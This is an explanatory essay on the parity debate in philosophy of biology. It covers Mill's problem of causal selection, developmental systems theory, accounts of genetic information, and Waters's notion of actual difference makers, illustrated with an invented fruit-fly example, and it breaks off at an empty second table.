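# Actual difference makers, causal specificity and the parity debate over genes

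## The question and the biology behind it

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether genes have a special place among the causes of an organism's features. The disagreement arises even over a process as basic as making RNA. For this, a cell needs a stretch of DNA to copy from, a supply of loose building blocks, and an enzyme, RNA polymerase, that links the blocks into a chain. The textbook chapter *Reading and organising the genome* lists these as the minimum requirements. If either the DNA or the enzyme is missing, the cell makes no RNA. Yet biologists say that the DNA determines the sequence of the RNA, and they do not say this of the polymerase.

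Does the biology justify singling out genes as causes, or do biologists do so out of habit? Philosophers call the practice of picking out one or a few of an effect's many causes to explain it causal selection. Developmental systems theorists think that organisms develop from, and inherit, a whole system of resources that includes genes. They defend the causal parity thesis, which holds that genes have no special causal standing among those resources. Kenneth Waters, James Woodward and Marcel Weber have each described something that might set genes apart. Waters proposes "actual difference makers", the causes that actually vary in a given population. Woodward proposes causal specificity, which is roughly how finely one can control an effect by setting its cause. Weber also uses specificity, but considers only changes that an organism could naturally undergo. All three argue from the details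 of how cells make proteins and use the same account of what a cause is.

### How a cell makes a protein

DNA is a double chain of nucleotides, each carrying one of four bases: adenine, thymine, guanine or cytosine (A, T, G, C). The bases pair in only two combinations, A with T and G with C, so a single strand can act as a template that determines which base fits opposite each of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* briefly defines a gene as a linear sequence of nucleotides in DNA. Biologists decide which sequences count as genes by what those sequences do.

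The first step is transcription. The two DNA strands separate locally, and RNA polymerase moves along one of them, adding the nucleotide that pairs with each base to a growing RNA chain. (RNA has uracil, U, where DNA has thymine.) If the template runs G, T, G, the RNA will run C, A, C. Other proteins unwind the DNA ahead of the polymerase, keep the process from stalling partway through a gene and end it in the right place. The polymerase works in much the same way whatever bases lie in front of it, so the order of bases in the RNA follows the order in the DNA.

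In bacteria the RNA is usually ready for use at once. In animals, plants and fungi, whose cells have nuclei, molecular machinery cuts certain pieces, the introns, out of the transcript and joins the remaining pieces, the exons, before the RNA leaves the nucleus. Biologists discovered these split genes in 1977. A year later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005), they discovered alternative splicing, in which a cell can join the exons of one transcript in several ways and so get several products from one gene. Different tissues, or one tissue at different stages of development, may splice the same transcript differently.

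The result is messenger RNA, whose chain of bases the cell translates into a chain of amino acids, or protein. The cell reads the bases in threes, called codons. With four possible bases in each of three places, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, but only 20 amino acids. Three codons mark the end of the chain and the other 61 specify amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. CAC and CAU both give histidine, for example, while CAA gives glutamine. The code is therefore redundant but not ambiguous, since the codon is enough to identify the amino acid but usually not the other way round.

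Transfer RNAs, a family of small RNA molecules, link the codon CAC to histidine, which it does not chemically resemble. Each transfer RNA has three bases at one end that pair with a codon, and a site at the other end where an amino acid attaches. Enzymes called aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases load each kind of transfer RNA with its proper amino acid, a step called charging. The ribosome, a large assembly of RNA and protein, then holds the messenger RNA in place while charged transfer RNAs pair with the codons one after another, and it joins each arriving amino acid to the chain.

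At the ribosome, the codon pairs with the transfer RNA, and the amino acid that the transfer RNA carries plays no part in the pairing. If a faulty enzyme loaded histidine's transfer RNAs with a different amino acid, the ribosome would insert that amino acid wherever the messenger RNA had CAC, even though the DNA was unchanged. As a physical fact about cells, the genetic code depends on the enzymes that load transfer RNAs at least as much as on the DNA.

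When biologists say that DNA determines a sequence, they are making a fairly narrow claim about order, such as which amino acid follows which in a protein. When Francis Crick set out what he called the central dogma of molecular biology in 1958, he wrote that by information he meant "the precise determination of sequence", either of bases in a nucleic acid or of amino acids in a protein. Making these molecules still requires the rest of the cell, since DNA alone in a tube of water makes nothing.

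Other parts of the cell besides DNA affect which RNA or protein it makes, not just whether it makes one. The splicing machinery affects which exons end up in the messenger RNA, and the charging enzymes affect which amino acid a codon yields. For the polymerase in a bacterium, though, it is partly right to say that DNA determines which RNA is made while the polymerase determines whether it is made.

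### Mill's problem

What, apart from people's interests or biases, could justify treating some causes as operative and others as background? Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, traces this question, which is older than molecular biology, to John Stuart Mill. In the stock example, someone drops a lit cigarette on a forest floor and the forest burns. The fire needed oxygen as much as it needed the cigarette, as Farrell points out in *Causal selection in context*, but nobody asked to explain the fire would mention the oxygen.

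Mill thought such choices were capricious. The philosopher David Lewis called them "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about the principles behind them. Lauren Ross, in *Explanation in Biology*, cites both as sceptics about whether causal selection has any principled basis. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, describes what looks like a philosophical consensus that the difference between a cause and a background condition depends on pragmatic interests rather than on the things themselves.

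In a forest fire, investigators blame the spark and treat oxygen as background, but in a factory the roles can be reversed. Suppose a factory process throws off sparks all day, so it runs in a sealed chamber with the air pumped out. If a seal fails and the chamber burns, investigators will blame the oxygen and treat the sparks as background. The chemistry of burning is the same in both places, and both fires needed a spark and oxygen together. The only difference may be in what people expected and cared about, or it may be in the surroundings, since the oxygen level varies in the chamber but not in the forest. The example is compatible with both readings, which is part of why the argument has lasted.

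Geneticists put genes in the foreground and the rest of the cell in the background. If the sceptical reading is right and only interest ever separates the two, then an explanation that cites genes partly reflects what interests geneticists, and a critic may fairly ask why anyone should share those interests.

Mill's problem is easy to confuse with the problem of what philosophers call "actual causation", which concerns rival candidates for the cause of a single event. Suppose that the cigarette sets the forest alight at noon, and that lightning strikes the same spot, by now burnt, at one o'clock. Without the cigarette, the forest would have burned anyway, an hour later. The cigarette still caused the fire, but it is surprisingly hard to construct a theory of causation that gives this result. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption. If the cigarette and the lightning had arrived at the same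 instant, each sufficient by itself, the fire would have been overdetermined, which poses a different difficulty for theories of causation.

In those cases the question is which candidate caused the effect. That question does not arise for the cigarette and the oxygen, or for DNA and polymerase, because both members of each pair are causes. Weber adds that causal selection in biology mainly concerns regularities, or what generally causes what in cells of some kind, rather than single events. He says it is controversial whether causal selection also arises for single events, but he thinks the two problems are similar enough for a solution to one to help with the other.

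### What makes something a cause

Waters and Weber both build on interventionism, Woodward's theory of causation. Its basic idea is that if X causes Y, changing X in the right way changes Y. Woodward treats X and Y as variables, which stand for properties and take different values. A variable might be the colour of a guinea pig's coat, with the values brown, grey and black, or the presence of a gene variant, with the values yes and no.

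The phrase "in the right way" needs the most explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both. Moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm, so the barometer reading is not a cause of storms. But if the experimenter looks at the weather and sets the needle to match, needle and storm will stay correlated even though the needle is being manipulated. Similarly, a doctor might give patients a drug that does nothing, and they might recover because being treated cheers them up. Giving the drug then improves their health, but not through any action of the drug itself.

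The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses cases like these to motivate the notion of an intervention, a "surgical" change to X that affects Y, if at all, only along a route that goes through X. The moon counts as a cause of the tides, even though no human can move it, because the theory concerns only what *would* happen under an intervention. An intervention on X is itself something that causes X to change, so the theory could not explain causation to a person who lacked the concept, and Woodward does not offer it as a reduction of that kind. This circularity does little harm when the theory is used to sort out claims about cells.

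According to the definition given in Ross's *Causal Explanation in Biology*, X causes Y if and only if there are background circumstances in which some intervention on X alone would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values.

This requirement is weak, because only one possible change has to make a difference. Changing the third base of the codon CAC to U leaves histidine in the protein, but changing it to A puts glutamine there, so the base is a cause of the protein's sequence. The relation also need not hold everywhere. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight gets too great. Woodward calls a causal generalisation invariant if it continues to hold over some range of changes, whether wide or narrow. The subtitle of Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, calls invariance "the kind of stability that matters". The concept suits biology, which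 has few if any strict laws but many relations that hold within limits.

The limits vary a good deal. The relation between codons and amino acids is the same in nearly all living things. The relation between a gene and a visible trait usually depends more on other conditions. When Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, working on fruit flies in the early twentieth century, crossed red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, all the offspring had red eyes, because one normal copy of the gene is enough for red. Replacing a normal copy with a purple one therefore leaves the eyes red in a fly with two normal copies, but turns them purple in a fly that already has one purple copy. The gene is a cause of eye colour in Woodward's sense, but the effect of changing one copy depends on the other copy.

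Let X be whether RNA polymerase is present and Y be whether the cell makes a certain RNA. Without the enzyme, the RNA does not appear, so polymerase is a cause. Ross treats it as one in her account of the lac operon, a group of bacterial genes for digesting lactose. When lactose binds to a repressor protein, the repressor comes off the DNA, and polymerase can then attach and transcribe the genes. An experimenter could also control the outcome by acting on the polymerase directly.

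A defender of genes might object that this changes the subject, because the question was why the RNA has *this* sequence and not another, and removing the enzyme leaves no sequence at all. The objection has some force. Ross uses the same reasoning to exclude oxygen from the explanation of a guinea pig's coat, since depriving the animal of oxygen affects whether it lives, not whether it is brown or black. But Farrell notes that an intervention on the polymerase's presence *or character* would affect the RNA sequence. A polymerase that often mispaired bases would produce different RNA from the same DNA. Such enzymes may be rare or missing in ordinary cells, but on an interventionist account, causation depends on what would follow from a change, not on how often the change occurs. So the polymerase is also a cause of the RNA having this sequence rather than another.

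Under interventionism, DNA and polymerase therefore both count as causes, while the barometer does not. The theory does not rank causes, so anyone who wants to rank them has to add something to it.

### What nobody disputes

Both sides of the parity debate accept that an organism needs more than genes. Farrell says it is now uncontroversial that organisms grow and develop through the interaction of many genetic and environmental factors, a view called the "interactionist consensus". Waters, who argues against parity, grants that factors in the cell are as causally necessary as genes, even for something as close to the DNA as an amino acid sequence. The biologist Günter Wagner, defending gene-centred research against one of its critics, conceded that "genes alone cannot make an organism".

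This rules out two short arguments. Things that are equally necessary may still differ in other ways, so the fact that genes do nothing without a cell around them doesn't show that genes and the rest of the cell are on a par. Changes in the environment can also change a trait, as when genetically identical plants reach different heights in different conditions, so the fact that a changed gene can do this doesn't set genes apart. According to *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, the live disagreement is over which causal variables biologists should systematically privilege in their explanations, and on what grounds.

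## The case for parity: developmental systems theory

Developmental systems theory came out of the study of animal behaviour more than molecular biology. Ducklings prefer the call of a mother of their own species. This preference seems innate, but it depends on each duckling having heard its own call, which sounds different from the mother's, while still in the egg. Shea (2011) retells the case in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations*. In 1953 the comparative psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected to words like "innate" because they hide the need to find out how a behaviour develops. He added that the organism, not its heredity, interacts with the environment, and that the organism is different at each stage. As Griffiths and Stotz explain in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, the effect of a gene or a temperature therefore depends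 on how the organism has developed up to that point.

Philosophers took up these ideas in the 1990s, mostly in response to Susan Oyama's book *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). In *Evolution's Eye* (2000), Oyama describes a developmental system as a "heterogeneous and causally complex mix of interacting entities and influences" that produces an organism's life cycle. The mix includes the organism itself, which contributes to its own future. In 1994, the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray developed a version of the theory in which the life cycle is what evolves, and each generation rebuilds it from what earlier generations passed on.

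### What organisms inherit

Griffiths and Gray note in *The Developmental Systems Perspective* that undergraduate textbooks typically define evolution as change in gene frequency because they presume that inheritance is genetic. But an egg cell contains more than DNA. In *Genetic Information*, Griffiths (2001) lists membranes, chemical gradients and organelles (the cell's working compartments), all of which the egg needs to develop normally. He focuses mainly on methylation, in which chemical groups attach to the DNA and block transcription of the genes they cover. Cells copy the pattern of these groups when they divide, and parents can pass patterns on to their offspring.

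Some of his examples lie outside the cell. In the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, genetically similar lineages differ radically in the form of their queens and the organisation of their colonies. When researchers moved eggs from one kind of colony to the other, the queens founded colonies of the kind that had raised them. The difference passes down through pheromones in the nest. Certain parasitic finches lay their eggs in the nests of the species that raised them. If a mother picks the wrong nest and the chick survives, its descendants will use the new host, with no change in their genes.

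Griffiths and Gray go further and include resources that no earlier generation made. They see a fundamental similarity between building a nest, maintaining an old one and living where there happen to be holes in trees. In all three cases natural selection may explain why the organism's life cycle uses the nest.

A long list of inherited things does little to settle the debate, since nobody doubted that mammals need vitamin C or that hermit crabs need shells. Shea applies a more demanding test by asking whether a change to the resource lasts across generations. A fruit fly puts RNA and proteins in her eggs, and their varying concentrations guide the layout of the embryo. If an experimenter alters the concentrations, a daughter may develop differently, but her own offspring will not, because what she puts in her eggs depends on her DNA. Natural selection cannot build on a change that disappears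 after one generation. The ants' pheromones pass this test, as do some methylation patterns. So some things besides DNA are inherited in the sense that matters for evolution, but fewer than Griffiths and Gray list.

### The demand for parity of reasoning

Oyama expected readers to object that everyone already believes in interaction, so her argument was unnecessary. She replied that she would love to stop making it, but the view she opposed kept coming back. In the passage, which Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021) quote in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, she blames the notion that "some influences are more equal than others". People who hold it suppose that the organism's form, or the information for it, exists before development starts and only has to reach the organism from the genes or the environment.

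Someone can accept that every trait needs both genes and environment and still ask whether intelligence is 50 or 70 percent genetic. Developmental systems theorists think this question continues the old nature-nurture dispute. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had argued that we can assign shares to the causes of an event only if those causes act independently, which in organisms they generally do not. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez accept that the causes interact but think many participants in the debate draw too pessimistic a conclusion, since interacting causes can still differ in ways we can describe and compare.

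Oyama uses "parity of reasoning", which means judging different factors by the same standard. Her paper *Causal Democracy and Causal Contributions in Developmental Systems Theory* (2000) explains that factors with similar effects on a developing organism are often given very different causal importance, and that comparing them exposes the assumption responsible. She calls causal symmetry "neither a platitude about multiple influences nor a denial of useful distinctions".

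Griffiths gives good examples of how selectively people attribute meaning to the causes of development. The temperature of a crocodile's nest determines the animal's sex, but nobody thinks that a warm nest is *about* being male. People do think of a "gay gene" as an instruction to be gay, even in a carrier who is straight. Evolutionary psychologists similarly describe the genome as containing a programme of the form "develop like this in these circumstances, like that in those". No one adds that the human genome contains an instruction to grow rudimentary limbs on exposure to the drug thalidomide, although the limbs depend on genes and circumstances in the same way.

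The inconsistency is real, but one can remove it either by describing temperatures and drugs as giving instructions too or by no longer describing genes that way. Parity of reasoning does not settle which to choose. It also does not rule out a standard that genes meet and nest temperatures fail when it is applied consistently to both. Much of the later debate has been a search for such a standard, and the first candidate was information.

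### The source and the channel

Griffiths's parity thesis holds that any defensible definition of information in developmental biology applies to genetic and non-genetic factors alike. This contradicts the claim, often made by biologists, that genes carry the information for an organism while the rest of the cell reads it.

He divides the definitions into two families. Causal definitions, which go back to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, equate information with reliable correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because the two occur together. This information travels from a source to a receiver over a channel, and the channel conditions are whatever has to stay fixed for the signal to reveal the state of the source. Intentional definitions equate information with the content of thoughts and sentences, which is about something and can be false.

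The argument for parity is strongest for causal information. Suppose that a plant has two variants of a gene, A and B, and grows in two soils. These are its heights:

| | Rich soil | Poor soil |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 40 cm | 20 cm |
| Variant B | 30 cm | 10 cm |

If a gardener plants everything in rich soil, a plant's height shows which gene variant it has, since 40 cm means A and 30 cm means B. The gene is the source and the soil is part of the channel. If the gardener plants only variant A, in mixed soils, these roles are reversed, and 40 cm means rich soil while 20 cm means poor. The plants' biology is the same in both gardens, and only what the gardener holds fixed has changed. Griffiths compares this to the old television test card. Because the station kept the picture constant, an engineer could use the screen to learn about the equipment instead of the broadcast.

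In this example, the gene and the soil even give the same amount of information about height. If all four combinations of gene and soil are equally common, there are four equally likely heights, or 2 bits of uncertainty (one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities). Learning either the gene or the soil leaves two possible heights and so removes 1 bit.

That equality, however, depends on the numbers in the table. If there were eight soils and two gene variants, with every combination equally common and producing a different height, the soil would account for 3 bits and the gene for 1. With eight variants and two soils, the figures would be reversed. The argument therefore shows that genes and environment both carry causal information, but not how much each carries.

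Moffatt (2011), in *Conflations in the Causal Account of Information Undermine the Parity Thesis*, objects that "causal information" conflates several independent accounts. The objection has some merit. Shannon's theory measures quantities and does not address what a signal means. For an account of meaning, parity theorists often cite the philosopher Fred Dretske, but on his theory a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes that thing certain. Hardly any gene or environment makes a trait certain, as Stegmann (2012) points out in *Varieties of Parity*. He thinks parity theorists do better to rely on Shannon's quantities, or on a looser account on which a factor carries information about a trait if it changes the trait's probability. The plant example still works on either account.

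### Seven readings of parity

Information is only one respect in which genes might be on a par with everything else. Stegmann went through the literature and found that writers who spoke of "parity" meant at least seven different things:

1. *Interactionism*: genetic and non-genetic factors are both causally necessary for development.
2. *Causal indistinctness*: they do not differ in what they contribute.
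3. *Millean parity*: both are causes, and causes form a single category, with no deep difference between a cause and a background condition.
4. *Millean capriciousness*: Millean parity holds, and practical interests alone settle which cause people pick out.
5. *No dichotomies*: genes and other factors do not form two fundamental kinds, with genes alone carrying information, replicating and controlling.
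6. *Informational parity*: on any workable account of information that covers genes, some non-genetic factors carry it too.
7. *Distributive parity*: for every kind of contribution that a gene makes, some non-genetic factor somewhere makes it as well, and vice versa.

Interactionism is a truism that both Griffiths and his opponents accept. Oyama sometimes seems to mean no more than this, as when she asks for a view of causality that gives "formative weight to all necessary influences".

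Causal indistinctness is false, and hardly anyone has defended it. When DNA is copied, the template and the enzyme plainly do different jobs. In *What is the Developmentalist Challenge?*, Griffiths and Knight (1998) dismissed this reading of their position as a straw-man parody. Critics had some excuse for reading it this way, because Griffiths and Gray (1994) had denied that what genes do is any more special than what many other factors do. In the same passage, they said there was much to say about the different roles of particular resources, but a hurried reader could easily miss how the two remarks fit together.

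Millean parity is the reading that matters most for the argument with Waters, who takes it to be the basic logic of parity arguments in general. On his reconstruction, parity theorists observe that a process has many causes and conclude that no fact about the world could justify singling one out, because they are all equally causes. Waters cites Jason Scott Robert and Lenny Moss as examples. Stegmann agrees that some developmental systems theorists reason this way. He interprets Robert as doing so when Robert claims that causal power lies in the relations within a network and not in any one entity.

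Griffiths, however, told Stegmann he accepts that the template alone determines the sequence of the product, so long as processes like RNA editing (in which the cell alters an RNA after transcribing it) are absent. Waters says nearly the same about bacteria. If Waters's argument succeeds, it may refute Robert without requiring Griffiths, the best-known defender of a parity thesis, to retract anything. In earlier work, Weber made a different objection to the Millean reading, that its truth depends on a general doctrine about causation, so no discovery about cells could count for or against it.

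Stegmann associates Millean capriciousness with Lisa Gannett, who argues that we single out genes for practical reasons. He finds it implausible that the choice follows no steadier principle.

Griffiths, Gray and Knight put forward the parity thesis as a denial of dichotomies. Griffiths and Knight accept that DNA and chemical gradients play different parts, but deny that the differences justify "the metaphysical distinctions currently built upon them". They have in mind the distinctions between information and material support, between replicators (things that get copied) and interactors (the bodies that face selection), and between controllers and what they control. Griesemer lists the dichotomy between genes and other resources first among the things that the developmental systems perspective rejects, in favour of a "causal democracy".

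This reading is contested, and whether it holds depends on the contrast. For replication, Stegmann thinks developmental systems theorists use the word too broadly. A bird's song, a membrane and a methylation pattern all recur in each generation, but by very different means. He follows Weber in reserving "hereditary replication" for copying in which a change to the factor passes to later generations and alters the trait it helps produce. Only a few non-genetic factors qualify, including some that cause inherited differences in flower symmetry and fruit fly eye colour.

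If control means having large effects, both genes and environmental factors can control development. The gene *eyeless*, which biologists call a master control gene, sets off a cascade of around 2,500 other genes that a fruit fly needs to make an eye. Temperature determines the sex of a turtle, and the presence of predators changes the body form of a water flea. Stegmann describes a narrower kind of control with the example of an early automatic loom, in which each movement depended on the holes in a punched card and not on the previous movement. A DNA template orders the steps of copying in the same way, and it remains an open question how many non-genetic factors do anything similar.

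Distributive parity comes from a remark by Griffiths and Gray in 2005 that other factors sometimes play DNA's important roles. The philosopher Karola Stotz gave the examples of splicing agents, which affect the sequence of an RNA, and RNAs that act as enzymes, a job once thought to belong to proteins. The claim that *every* role has a counterpart on the other side goes beyond what Griffiths, Gray and Stotz wrote. It is false in at least one direction, since nucleic acids do not catalyse the reactions that attach phosphate or methyl groups. In the other direction, Weber counted 18 roles of DNA and suggested that a few may be unique to it. Destroying a single DNA molecule can kill a cell, for example. Weber also claimed that DNA's *combination* of roles is unique, which Stegmann finds better supported than any claim about a single role. But a ribosome presumably has a unique combination of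 roles too, so this gives DNA only a weak sort of privilege.

### Looking for information that only genes have

The biologist John Maynard Smith accepted the source-and-channel argument. He wrote in 2000 that a gene for achondroplasia, a condition that shortens the limbs, carries information about adult form. But he added that a baby's environment equally carries information about growth, since a malnourished baby will be underweight. To keep genes special, he turned to intentional information and tried to ground it in natural selection, an approach called teleosemantics. On this view, a gene is about the effect for which selection favoured it. For example, the defective haemoglobin gene that spread in some human populations because it protects against malaria carries information about malaria resistance.

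Griffiths answers that natural selection has shaped more than genes. The finch's habit of imprinting on a host evolved, and so did the machinery that copies methylation patterns, so by Maynard Smith's own standard the traces through which they work also carry information. He also thinks Maynard Smith's theory fits the genetic code badly. The codon CCC specifies proline even in a stretch of junk DNA that selection never favoured, and even if a biotechnologist inserted it by mistake, hoping for leucine. Biologists work out what a codon specifies from actual causal relations in the cell, without considering the gene's history. This objection seems decisive about the code, whether or not genes also carry information about traits.

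Maynard Smith also suggested that genes are symbols, because nothing in the chemistry of a gene connects it with the trait it helps produce. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that this compares the remote effects of genes with the immediate effects of other causes. The immediate effects of DNA are as much a matter of chemistry as those of any other cause. Maynard Smith then amended the proposal so that a cause is symbolic if it acts through an evolved receptor that could have given it a different significance. But some insects lay their eggs on whatever plant they tasted as larvae, and the taste of a leaf acts through a receptor of this kind, so it would also count as symbolic.

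An earlier idea of Maynard Smith's, developed with Eörs Szathmáry, seems more promising, as Griffiths says. Most inheritance systems can take only a few states. They thought methylation, for example, could only switch existing genes on or off. DNA is different because its units combine in any order and at any length, so the number of possible sequences has no limit. They thought human language was the only other system with this property. If genes have vastly more settings than anything else in development, that may be a good reason to treat them as the source and the rest as the channel.

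Griffiths objects to how Maynard Smith and Szathmáry count possibilities. Suppose there are 1,000 possible genomes and 3 possible arrangements of membranes, and each combination yields a different organism, making 3,000 outcomes. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry in effect credit the genes with all 3,000, by letting the membranes vary as well, but credit the membranes with only 3, by holding the genome fixed. One could just as well credit the membranes with 3,000 and the genes with 1,000. He adds that the number of genetic possibilities depends on the rest of the system. If the cell's machinery turned most sequences into the same few results, even a long genome would have few states with different effects.

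Both points are fair, but a difference remains. If we vary each factor while holding the other fixed, the genes still produce 1,000 outcomes and the membranes 3. Griffiths accepts such differences. He calls unlimited heredity an important empirical property of DNA and objects only to treating it as a division between information and matter. Readers who never wanted that metaphysical division may feel that Griffiths has conceded what interests them.

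Godfrey-Smith's own proposal is more modest. He identifies three similarities between protein synthesis and human systems of symbols that no non-genetic mechanism of development appears to share, and argues that they make sense of talk of "coding". Stegmann notes that these similarities explain why scientists find the language attractive but do not amount to a kind of information. Griffiths's position is close to Godfrey-Smith's. He accepts that there is a genetic code but insists that it only relates codons to amino acids, and that there is no code for arms or eyes.

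Shea applies teleosemantics differently and calls the result a friendly amendment to developmental systems theory. He asks whether a factor belongs to a system that evolved *in order to* pass selected traits down the generations, whatever those traits are. DNA plausibly does. Even single-celled organisms proofread and repair it, and the genetic code seems to have evolved so that the most common copying errors substitute a chemically similar amino acid. Genes therefore carry what he calls inherited representations. A gene represents that the environment is of a certain kind and instructs the organism to develop a certain trait. The representation can be false if the environment has changed, and the organism can fail to follow the instruction.

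Most non-genetic factors fail this test, including the crab's shell, the fly's chemical gradients and probably cell membranes. Methylation and similar marks on DNA probably pass, and perhaps human imitation does too. Between the ages of about three and five, children begin to copy even the pointless steps in a demonstration, whereas chimpanzees skip them to get the reward. This kind of copying would preserve a useful practice, such as a way of preparing food, whose benefits no individual could check.

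On Shea's account, genes have a special property, but they share it with a few other things. This is still a form of parity, and he considers it bolder and more testable than the claim that every resource counts. His account inherits one weakness from Maynard Smith's theory, because what a gene represents depends on its past, while developmental biologists mostly want to know how the gene works now. Griffiths later tried to meet that need in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information in development and evolution* (2017), which starts from Crick's idea of the precise determination of sequence and applies it beyond the genes.

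### Gene-centred research as a method

In 1998, Kenneth Schaffner conceded that genes have causal parity with other molecules, in that each is necessary for a trait and they are sufficient only together. But he defended research that starts from genes. Weber classes this reply, along with a later one by Waters, as methodological, meaning that biologists may concentrate on genes because it is a fruitful way to make discoveries, whatever the metaphysics of causes turns out to be. In a commentary on Schaffner's paper, Griffiths and Knight welcomed its molecular detail, which they thought undercut the popular picture of genes as units that produce traits through the black box of development.

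The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a similar point as a criticism, saying that developmental systems theory offers aspiring researchers nothing they can use. Griffiths rejects this in *The Fearless Vampire Conservator*, and he has scientific support, since psychologists had been studying behavioural development this way for decades before philosophers noticed. But even Shea, who is sympathetic, says that the theory motivates relatively little research.

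The success of genetics also supports gene-centred explanation less than one might expect. Griffiths distinguishes bottom-up from top-down research. A bottom-up researcher starts from a DNA sequence, works out its product and tries to infer what the product does in development. A top-down researcher starts from a developmental process, finds out which gene products take part and only then looks for the DNA. Top-down researchers will encounter the non-genetic causes along the way, and Griffiths thinks developmental biologists work top-down at least as much as bottom-up. Much of what is considered gene-centred research may therefore already be the kind he recommends.

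Genes are easy to sequence and alter, which gives biologists a methodological reason to start with them. That reason would weaken if membranes or methylation patterns one day became equally easy to manipulate, even though DNA would still do what it does now. Anyone who thinks that DNA is a different sort of cause, and not merely a convenient place to begin, therefore needs an argument about causation itself.

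## Waters: the cause that actually varies in a population

Waters offers an argument of this kind in his 2007 paper, in answer to Mill. He claims that when biologists single out a cause, they usually pick one that actually varies among the individuals they are studying and accounts for how those individuals differ. Whether a cause does this is a fact about the individuals, so the choice need not reflect anyone's bias.

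On this view, investigators blame the cigarette for the forest fire and the oxygen for the factory fire because different things vary in the two places.

Waters needs the restriction to actual variation because Woodward's test for being a cause is easy to pass. Kõiv (2023), in *Genetically caused trait is an interactive kind*, uses the example of speaking Estonian. Most adults who speak Estonian would not be speaking it now if they had been born with a certain mutation in the region linked to Hutchinson-Gilford syndrome, because they would have died in their teens. Some change to their genes would therefore have changed whether they speak Estonian, which is all that Woodward requires, but no geneticist would call speaking Estonian a genetically caused trait for that reason.

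### Genes as difference makers

Waters modeled his account on classical genetics, which studied inheritance through breeding experiments. Morgan and his co-workers developed most of classical genetics between 1910 and about 1930, without knowing what genes were made of or what they did in a cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a "difference principle" that Waters proposed in 1994 to describe how the group reasoned. Under this principle, a difference in a gene causes a uniform difference in a trait, given a particular set of other genes and a particular environment.

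On this classical concept, the gene for purple eyes is the place on the chromosome where a difference between two flies makes their eyes differ. Many genes contribute to the pigments of a fly's eye, so the "purple" gene does not build a purple eye by itself. The phrase "gene for" a trait suggests that it does, but Radick says in *Making sense of Mendelian genes* that thoughtful biologists have been warning against that reading for more than a century.

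The difference principle allowed Morgan's group to explain how eye colour passes from parents to offspring without knowing how the eye develops. This limits what the principle can support. If a change in one gene turns red eyes purple, that gene explains the difference between red and purple flies, but it may explain very little about how either fly developed eyes. Waters's 2007 account extends the same kind of reasoning to causes of any sort, in any population.

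### The two definitions

Waters defines both *the* actual difference maker and *an* actual difference maker. In both definitions, X is a cause, Y is an effect, and p is a population whose members may be organisms, cells or molecules.

X is **the** actual difference maker with respect to Y in p if and only if:

1. X causes Y, in Woodward's sense.
2. Y actually varies among the individuals in p.
3. The relationship between X and Y is invariant across all the values that other variables actually take in p.
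4. The actual variation in X *fully accounts* for the actual variation in Y.

To fully account for the variation, X has to pass three tests:

- (a) Individuals in p with the same value of X have the same value of Y.
- (b) If an intervention gave every individual the X value that one of them already had, they would no longer differ in Y.
- (c) There is no other variable Z for which the following holds: an intervention that gave one or more individuals a Z value already found in p would change Y values in p.

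X is **an** actual difference maker with respect to Y in p if and only if:

1. X causes Y, in Woodward's sense.
2. Y actually varies among the individuals in p.
3. The relationship "X causes Y" is invariant over at least part of the range of values that other variables actually take in p.
4. The actual variation in X *partially accounts* for the actual variation in Y.

The only test here is whether an intervention that gave one or more individuals an X value already found in p would change Y values in p.

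Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, calls this a "swapping intervention", because it replaces one individual's value with another's. If every individual has the same value, swapping changes nothing, so a uniform factor cannot be an actual difference maker. Ward illustrates this with skin damage from the sun. People differ in their time spent in the sun, the melanin in their skin and how much sunscreen they use, and all three are actual difference makers. The sun's total output of ultraviolet radiation also causes the damage, but it is the same for everyone.

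In a case like this, Waters classes the sun's output as a potential difference maker, which is any cause by Woodward's standard that fails Waters's further conditions. Such a cause can still vary. If the temperature in a greenhouse drifts by half a degree and the plants grow the same regardless, temperature is only a potential difference maker for their height.

### Six flies

Suppose that a student has six fruit flies, each with two copies of either the normal or the purple variant of an eye-colour gene. In this invented example, the purple variant gives purple eyes at 25°C but red ones at 18°C, while the normal variant gives red eyes at both temperatures. Every fly also needs a pigment enzyme, which comes from another gene. Without it, the eyes are white. The student raises all six flies at 25°C:

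| Fly | Gene variant | Temperature | Pigment enzyme | Eye colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 25°C | present | red |
| 2 | normal | 25°C | present | red |
| 3 | normal | 25°C | present | red |
| 4 | purple | 25°C | present | purple |
| 5 | purple | 25°C | present | purple |
| 6 | purple | 25°C | present | purple |

The gene causes eye colour, since giving fly 4 the normal variant would have made its eyes red. Eye colour varies among the flies. No other cause in the table varies, so no other variation could disrupt the relationship, and the third condition holds. Flies with the same variant have the same eye colour, which satisfies test (a). All six flies would have red eyes if they all had the normal variant and purple eyes if they all had the purple variant, which satisfies test (b). For test (c), the student can only swap one fly's temperature or enzyme for another's. These are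 the same in every fly, so no eye would change colour.

The gene is therefore *the* actual difference maker for eye colour among these flies. The enzyme and the temperature are only potential difference makers, even though removing the enzyme would have a more drastic effect than any of the genetic changes in the table.

Test (c) makes sense only if Z is read as a cause that acts separately from X. The gene must affect eye colour through a chain of chemical steps, and the products of those steps also differ between red-eyed and purple-eyed flies. Swapping one of those products would change a fly's eye colour, so on a literal reading the gene would fail the test because of its own effects.

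Now suppose that the student had raised flies 3 and 6 in a cooler room:

| Fly | Gene variant | Temperature | Pigment enzyme | Eye colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
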